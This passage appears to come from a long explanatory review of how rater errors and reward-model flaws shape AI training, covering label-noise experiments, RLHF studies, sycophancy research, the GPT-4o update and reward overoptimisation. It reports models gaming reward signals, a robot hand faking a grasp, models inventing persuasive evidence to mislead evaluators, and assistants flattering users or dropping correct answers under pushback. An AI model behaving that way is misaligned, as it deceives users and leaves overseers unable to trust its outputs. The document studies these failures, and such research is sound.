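A model that always takes the likeliest move escapes this limit, because its choice is in effect the result of a vote among the experts. Similarly, a model trained by the supervisor who pressed the wrong button at random must always give the likelier answer to beat that supervisor. If it picked answers at random with the probabilities it had learned, it would reproduce the supervisor's error rate.

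In chess, the vote mattered most in a small number of positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, choosing moves at the lowest temperature raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

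The paper suggests that the model capped at 1500 failed to beat its teachers because they were too alike. Random mistakes may explain most of the gap between a player rated 1000 and one rated 1500, but they don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. In positions that came up often enough to compare, moves varied less in the 1500-capped games than in the lower-rated games. A simpler possible explanation is that about 1500 was the best this design could manage, since all the models were small and played without being shown the board.

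The paper's experiments removed errors from human play, but Zhang and colleagues say the experiments are not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### Combining what different experts know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this removal of errors "skill denoising". It also describes "skill selection", where a model takes each answer from the people who know the subject, and "skill generalisation", where it combines different people's knowledge to answer questions that none of them could answer.

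Researchers invented a world of fictional people and places and created simulated experts who wrote about it. In the denoising test, each expert had only 20% of the facts right. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned from 100 of these experts and then got more than 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most likely answer. When it instead sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities (temperature 1), its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

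A teacher who is wrong four times out of five can be this useful only when each question has many possible wrong answers. The experts' false beliefs were spread over many names, so the correct name could still be the most common. If the questions had been yes/no, all the errors on a question would have been the same wrong answer, and the model would have learned to give it.

Skill selection can work even when most people are wrong about a subject, as long as those who are right write more about it. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. Each is right 70% of the time over an equal mix of the two. If the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text and the doctor 90% of the medical text, a model that simply reproduces the text is right on

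0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%

of questions in both fields. It beats both experts even at temperature 1. The proof for chess does not rule this out, because it assumed that every expert was equally likely to have supplied any decision. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that whoever does better on a question must also tend to be the one who writes more about it.

In skill generalisation, one expert might know which company a person works for and another which city the company is in. A model that has learned both facts could name the city where the person works, although neither expert can. This goes beyond averaging because the model must combine the two facts. Simple, reusable facts make this easier, since the model can learn each one once instead of memorising every combination.

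These experiments show what is possible under favourable conditions. In the denoising test, the researchers made each simulated expert err at random, independently of the others. They acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which limits how much averaging can help.

### Five judges with the same blind spot

Suppose five judges each get 70% of yes/no questions right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

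10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time. With 25 such judges the figure is about 98%, and it approaches 100% as more join.

Now suppose that all five make the same mistake on 20% of the questions and are right 87.5% of the time on the rest, again independently. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, because 0.8 × 87.5% = 70%. On the questions without the shared mistake, the majority is right 98.4% of the time. On the others it is always wrong, so its overall accuracy is

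0.8 × 98.4% = 78.7%.

Adding more judges can raise this to 80% but no further. Someone who knew only that each judge was 70% accurate could not tell which of these panels they had.

A model trained on the judges' answers has the same limit if it has no other source of information. So does a model that averages one judge's answers over many similar cases, as Goldberg's formulas did.

### Whether this applies to human ratings

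Some people have argued that the experiments with noisy labels make flawed human ratings look less dangerous. Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) is a fictional dialogue between Simplicia, who is hopeful about current training methods, and Doomimir, who argues much as Yudkowsky does. Simplicia accepts that, in theory, systematic errors in ratings could favour a model that games its training. But she points out that networks learned to read digits even with 20 noisy labels for every correct one, and asks why biased ratings should lead to human extinction rather than a small drop in performance.

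Simplicia argues that abstract arguments about networks have been wrong before, though she doesn't insist that digits are a good guide to advanced AI. Training often finds a function that works on new cases, even though most functions that fit the training data would fail on them. Someone reasoning from that fact alone might have expected networks always to fail on new cases.

The dialogue breaks off before Doomimir responds to the point about noisy labels. Readers continued the argument in the comments, where the alignment researcher John Wentworth took Doomimir's side. The main reply to Simplicia was that the correct digit had always been at least as common in the labels as any wrong one. Yudkowsky's warning about predictable rater errors concerns cases where people's most common answer is wrong, and the same experiments suggest that a network would learn the wrong answer in those cases.

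One commenter objected that labelling many ones, but fewer than half, as sevens is also a simple and regular error. If regular errors were so harmful, accuracy should drop steadily as they become more common, but in the experiments it barely dropped. The reply was that the network picks the likelier label, so accuracy should hardly change until "seven" becomes the more common label for ones, and then collapse. Some measured curves fell sooner than this predicts, perhaps because the networks had too little data to average out the noise.

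The reply to Simplicia is right that the experiments support optimism about rater errors that still leave the correct answer as the most common one. The clinicians and chess players add evidence from real human judgement. But the reply doesn't establish how often most raters get a case wrong. If they did so on 2% of a model's cases, copying them would lower its accuracy by about two percentage points, which is close to the small drop Simplicia expected.

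Other commenters disputed how much a small drop would matter. An accuracy of 90% is respectable for reading digits but could be disastrous for a powerful system that acts many times. If errors were independent, even a system that avoided catastrophic errors in 99.9% of its decisions would have only a 37% chance of making 1,000 decisions without one. One reader pointed out that errors might not be independent, because a system that reflects on its goals could notice a decision that was inconsistent with the rest and reconsider it.

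Rolnick and colleagues could measure the effect of bad labels because they had correctly labelled test images, and they stress that such tests remain necessary. Many of the tasks that people rate have no equivalent set of correct answers. When raters disagree, developers know that some of them are wrong and can collect more ratings, but they can't detect a mistake that all the raters share from the ratings alone.

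## What flawed human judgement has taught models to do

Raters who share a blind spot may never disagree about it, but their mistake can still show in what the trained model does. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers used a person's choices between short clips to train a simulated robot to grasp a ball. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

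Because a flat picture shows little depth, a robot hand hovering in front of the ball looked much like one closed around it, and the person approved of both. More comparisons through the same camera would not have helped, because the person would have kept making the same mistake. Training made the robot repeat the movements that people had preferred, which required no concept of a camera or of deception.

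The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to judge. Since this changed what the person could see, it is good evidence that the poor view had caused the false grasp, although OpenAI's post gives no before-and-after figures. The robot had satisfied the person at a glance but would not have satisfied the same person with a better view.

### Wrong answers that convince a hurried reader

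Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for a similar effect in language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's ratings.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, each had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

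The researchers could check these verdicts against more careful ones. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had decided the correct answers to the reading questions. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for its problem, which averaged 34.

Training made the evaluators much more likely to approve of wrong work:

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
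|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with two simple tests as the reward | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so laziness does not explain the result.

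Before training, the model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when it defended a wrong answer. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented, including statistics, was more persuasive. Its wrong programs became harder to read, so the students evaluating them relied more on the few tests they wrote themselves. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

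Wen and colleagues also trained models using correctness itself as the training signal. These models gave more correct answers than the models trained on the flawed signals, and their wrong answers fooled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed signals caused the harm, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found a serious problem with the reading task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training program cut each story off after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened stories, judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

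Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general chat preferences as the signal, this time giving both models the story and using a newer language model that could read longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49%, about the level of guessing, to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the text that was originally missing, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the reward did not rise at the expense of accuracy as it had in the original experiment, so the original result also depended on the older model or other details of the set-up.

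Wen and colleagues defend their design in a parallel version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They write that many developers cut off long texts. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Both points are reasonable, but the original paper presented the set-up as ordinary practice without mentioning either restriction.

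The human results still stand as measurements, since Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study, but it is unclear how often ordinary training would produce them. The evaluators whose mistakes the study counted did not provide the training signal in either task. In the reading task, the clearest cause is that the judge lacked the source, which is a flaw in the information supplied and not in human reasoning.

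The programming result is better evidence about human judgement. In a pilot, the researchers found that people typically ran only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The experiment's code had faults here too. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which might have encouraged dense code. Still, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

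In both tasks, the trained model did well on a quick check but badly on a slow one. The repeated reading experiment also shows that a signal built from ordinary people's preferences can greatly improve accuracy once the judge has the relevant text.

### What raters overlook

Raters also make predictable mistakes when the evidence is in front of them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of online workers to give model outputs an overall score from 1 to 5 and another group to mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less, perhaps because they take more effort to find.

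Hosking and colleagues then used a hidden instruction to tell the models to write either assertively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Because the instruction might also change how many mistakes the models made, the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves and compared their findings with the workers'. The workers underestimated the rate of factual errors by about 5 percentage points in cautious text, 16 in text written without an instruction about tone, and 22 in assertive text.

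The workers reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text. The careful check found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. A model trained on these verdicts could therefore gain approval by sounding more confident without becoming more accurate.

Hosking and colleagues have shown the flaw in the raters' judgement, but it is plausible rather than certain that training on human preferences has made models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than models from the company Cohere that received similar quality scores. However, the companies' models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

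An annotator may also disagree with their own earlier rating. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases in two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. One annotator rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

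These were extreme cases of a common problem. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two similar prompts, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 36% of comparisons. Some of those prompts deserved different ratings, but even when two prompts meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of comparisons.

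The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, so including them lowered the average harm rating as well as making it less precise. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. On those prompts, a model trained on the original majority labels would learn the opposite answer from one trained on the remaining annotators' majority labels.

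The paper's abstract gives the 13-point figure as the change in the mean rating after removing inconsistent annotators, but the analysis reports it as the gap between the two halves of the annotators. If the halves gave equal numbers of ratings, removing one would change the overall mean by only half that gap.

Nor does the gap prove that inconsistent annotators are more tolerant of harm. Carelessness alone can produce a bias on a scale that ends at 100. Suppose a prompt deserves a 95, and an annotator gives it 95 four times out of five but otherwise clicks anywhere on the scale, for an average of 50. The annotator's mean rating will be

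0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86.

Collecting more ratings of this kind would give a more exact estimate of 86 but would never recover the 95. Consistency and high ratings may also go together because a person who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, but averaging does not remove the difference, whatever its cause.

Ghafouri and colleagues found no personal characteristics that developers could use to screen out inconsistent annotators. They also leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model. They measured a bias in the signal, but had no ground truth to show which half of the annotators was closer to it and no trained model to show what the bias would do.

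### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the best-studied behaviour that researchers have traced to human preferences. In AI research, the word means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five AI assistants it tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

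The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked. When the researchers challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In these cases, the assistants gave worse answers than they had shown they could give.

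To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from a public set of human preferences that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more authoritative or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a rater would choose a response, with the other features held equal.

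Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters chose. Raters also favoured truthfulness, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. But when a small advantage is present in thousands of comparisons, a model trained on them can learn to match users' beliefs as a general rule.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each one, wrote or generated several replies to a user who believed it. Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained partly on human preferences, scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the reply that agreed, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

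Human raters also generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These raters were not the people with the mistaken beliefs, so flattery cannot explain their choices. They had no access to the internet and sometimes failed to tell a good argument for a false claim from a good argument for a true one.

The researchers then measured the effect of this failure. They told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception and had a judge pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, a judge that always preferred the truth still picked a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, presumably because no truthful one was available. The Claude 2 reward model picked one about 75% of the time. So on roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model picked a false reply when a truthful one was available.

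During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more sycophantic feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose among an ordinary model's answers, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues conclude that human preferences are part of the cause, and their evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

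Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a bias in raters' preferences will make a model more sycophantic. In the standard mathematical description of this kind of training, the probability of each answer grows in proportion to

e^(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when this quantity is higher, on average, for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user.

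Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake in 40% of its answers, and every such answer receives the same small bonus over every correction. If the bonus multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5, the rate rises from 40% to 50%. The same bonus would raise a rate of 1% to only about 1.5%. A small bias therefore has little effect on a model that almost never endorses a particular mistake, but a larger effect on one that sometimes endorses it and sometimes corrects it.

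Shapira and colleagues also prove how raters' preference for agreement becomes a bonus in the reward model. In experiments that included deliberately biased preferences, the size and sign of the bonus predicted which way the model's behaviour moved. This is evidence that raters' preferences can cause sycophancy, but it does not show how much of any particular assistant's sycophancy came from them.

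### Sycophancy before preference training

Some sycophancy appears before a model is trained on people's comparisons of answers. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from "base" models with only pretraining to the finished assistants, and found two behaviours with different origins.

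One tendency was to follow a claim included in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and every base model did this. The base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong, and later training largely preserved this ranking. Pretraining on human text could plausibly teach this habit, since what a professor says about a subject is often true. Mentioning option B without endorsing it also made B a more likely answer, so part of the effect was not deference.

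The other behaviour was giving up an answer when the user objected. The researchers let each model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers, and almost always kept the ones they held most firmly. The finished assistants gave up more than half of the correct answers they held loosely. Even of the fifth they held most firmly, they gave up between 6% and 52%, depending on the model.

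An objection that named a wrong answer was even more effective. The finished assistants switched to that answer on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, they gave that answer on only 12% to 52%.

This habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model copies demonstrations, so human preferences cannot be the whole explanation. In the Tülu 3 family of models, it was strongest at that stage, and later training on preferences seems to have reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew with every stage. The main tests used small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions that the models answered without reasoning first, so the percentages may not carry over to today's leading assistants.

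Yao and colleagues also show why a common measure of sycophancy can mislead. Most tests count how often a model changes its answer, but a model does so only if the user's claim shifts it by more than its original answer's lead. If a claim shifts a model by 2 points on some scale, the model will change an answer with a lead of 1 but keep one with a lead of 3. Training after the base stage made the leads two to twenty times larger. The finished models therefore changed fewer answers in response to claims that came with the question, even where those claims influenced them as much as before. Larger leads also made the models less likely to change wrong answers in response to correct suggestions.

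Researchers do not yet agree on what a sycophancy score should measure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five main ways of testing for sycophancy and point out that the research had not examined whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three suspected types of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the models' words identified the type 57.8% of the time, but the types could be told apart perfectly using the models' internal activity. Two models with the same score could therefore be sycophantic for different reasons, and a remedy for one might not work on the other.

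### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to the training signal. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, and OpenAI thought this feedback had probably amplified the model's sycophancy.

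OpenAI blames the new signal only in part. The update also added newer data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. The company believed that these changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. Its account does not compare the update with and without the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI was best placed to know the cause, and it thought users' hasty approval had probably contributed, but the evidence is weaker than for the robot hand, where changing the evaluator's view solved the problem.

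Users' approval contributed to the decision to release the model. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked it. The model also did well on OpenAI's automated tests, though none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions.

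The testers' doubts were closer to OpenAI's considered view. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the updated model did better on what people liked at the time but fell short of the company's own written standard. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users in a trial seemed to like the model.

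## What happens when a model is optimised to score well

A model that predicts whether ChatGPT users will give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down has learned something useful, but training another model to win their approval is riskier. When a reward model is only used to predict ratings, the answers it rates haven't been selected for their scores, so the few it overrates barely affect its average accuracy. A model that searches for high scores will find those overrated answers, because being overrated is one way to score highly.

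### Choosing the top-scored answer

The simplest search is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a judge picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the quality of the answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A noisy judge's score is the quality plus a random error with the same spread. Over all the answers, the errors average zero. But the top-scored of 100 answers has an expected score of about 3.5 and an expected quality of only 1.8. For bell curves centred on zero,

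expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error),

which here is half the score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Random errors make the search less efficient, but more answers still lead to better ones.

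Rare, large errors can reverse the gain. Suppose a second judge scores ordinary answers perfectly, but one answer in 1,000 has a true quality of −5 and contains a trick that makes the judge give it a 10. Given two answers at random, this judge picks the better one 99.8% of the time, while the noisy judge does so only 75% of the time. The table shows the expected quality of the answer each judge picks.

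| Answers to choose from | Noisy judge | Judge fooled by the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | −2.0 |

The trick appears in 1% of batches of 10 answers but in 63% of batches of 1,000, and the fooled judge picks it whenever it appears. A reward model fitted to many noisy ratings could resemble this judge. The raters' random errors would average out, but the model would misjudge a kind of answer it had never seen. It would be far more accurate than its raters but would still produce worse results when choosing from large enough batches.

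### How reinforcement learning searches

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to produce high-scoring answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the usual steps of RLHF.

1. A model already fine-tuned on demonstrations writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the answer they prefer.
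2. A reward model learns to predict these choices, with the same formula that turned comparisons of backflips into scores.
3. The model in training, called the policy, writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.
4. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point.

With the penalty, the reward for an answer is

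reward model's score − λ × log(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has doubled an answer's probability and λ is 0.1, the answer loses 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far the policy has moved. It is zero for a policy that has not changed. Best-of-n also has a KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers.

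The penalty is there because the reward model learned from the starting model's answers. As the policy moves away from that model, it writes answers unlike any that people compared, and the reward model's scores become less trustworthy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly a weak penalty magnifies mistakes. In the ideal solution, overrating an answer by N points multiplies its odds relative to a correctly rated answer by e^(N/λ), where λ is the penalty weight. A one-point error multiplies the odds by 2.7 when λ is 1 and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

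### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimised before higher scores stop meaning better answers. Human ratings of every policy would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

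The labels contained no mistakes, since the gold model's opinion was the ground truth by definition. Even so, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

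If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the best-of-n gain is 0.9 when d = 1, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and falls back to zero when d = 10. Beyond that, the policy is worse than the model it started from. These values are only illustrative, because reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt. The largest experiment, with 60,000 answers, reached a d of about 3.2.

The decline is slower in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and disappears when d is 7.4. Whatever the constants, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning and at twice the peak distance for best-of-n. However, reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement. The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward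 model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

The general principle is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen. Random error in the proxy makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's score, which lowers a. They attribute most of b to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra words no longer help.

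Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, as the proxy grew, a stayed about the same and b shrank, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

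The KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far but did not improve its gold score at any given distance. The effect was the same as ending training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that the path the policy takes during training can affect its true reward. Moving the penalty's reference point to the current policy several times during training gave a significantly higher true reward than using a weaker penalty throughout, although the two should be equivalent in theory.

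These experiments leave out the raters' own mistakes. If a rater approves of a robot hand that is only hovering in front of a ball, that judgement is wrong before any reward model learns from it, and optimising against the reward model causes a further loss. The experiments also leave out deliberate manipulation. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak for it, and warned that the formulas might not hold for more capable policies.

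### Errors too extreme for the penalty

Using a KL penalty relies on the assumption that a policy cannot gain much false reward by moving a short distance from where it started. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this assumption fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than on a bell curve.

Suppose the chance that an answer is overrated by more than t points is 1/t². One in a trillion of the starting model's answers is then overrated by more than a million points. A policy that produces such answers one time in 100,000 gains at least 10 points of average reward, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.00015 nats. Its average quality hardly changes, because the rest of its answers are the same as before. The policy can gain more reward with a smaller KL divergence by making even more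 extreme answers slightly more common.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true quality of the best policy rise without limit. Gold scores fell in the 2022 experiments, so the errors there probably did not meet these conditions. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

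They found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. One, which they tested only on random strings of tokens, gave scores close to a bell curve. The other, Starling 7B-alpha, did the same on text written by a language model, but its scores on random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward while diverging from the original model by 13 nats. Future reward models could behave differently. A cap on the reward would prevent the failure, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a penalty based on another measure of distance, the Rényi divergence, can also prevent unlimited false gains.

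### Measurements on newer models

Experiments from 2026 still find quality falling as scores rise, although a better judge can delay or prevent the fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, even when they randomly flipped a third of the labels. A formula based on log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both formulas imply that the returns from extra data diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

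Their theory also suggests that the KL divergence should grow in line with log M, so ten times as much data justifies optimising about 2.3 nats further. Going beyond that risks exploiting the proxy's errors, while stopping earlier leaves some of the information in the data unused.

Many developers now replace the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results.

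With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. At the start of medical training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the credit the policy had newly earned from the judge, and by the end it rejected 65%. The judge often gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the policy was still improving on HealthBench when training ended. The panel still rejected 15% to 21% of newly earned credit on medical questions, but this share did not grow.

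The stronger judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

In two other experiments, the quality of answers declined. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the training reward of an 8-billion-parameter model rose while a panel's scores for it fell, partly because the judge gave credit for information that the answer did not contain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a policy that covered more of its rubric but did worse than the untrained model on physicians' criteria for an appropriate answer. The rubric added up points for each criterion, so meeting several easy criteria could compensate for missing a critical one. Requiring related criteria to be met together improved the answers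 without reducing coverage.

The trained models in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading companies' models probably have. The studies are better evidence that the pattern still appears with newer judges and tasks than that it affects any particular commercial model.

### When the more accurate judge trains the worse model

If search exposes a judge's worst mistakes, the judge's accuracy on a fixed test may be a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) concluded that accuracy alone can be an inadequate predictor. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones.

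Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar reversal in creative writing. Their gold model was trained on Reddit votes on stories. They trained smaller judges on its labels, some to reason before giving a verdict and others to give only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on pairs of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. In another test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later, 82.3%-accurate version of that judge.

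The gold model's ratings may be unreliable here. In one setting, 94% of the stories that the verdict-only judge's policy wrote at its peak began with the same line, and the gold model still rated them highly. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare the two kinds of policy, it picked the verdict-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. The judges were also trained differently, so reasoning may not have caused the reversal. Larger judges generally helped, including judges larger than the policy.

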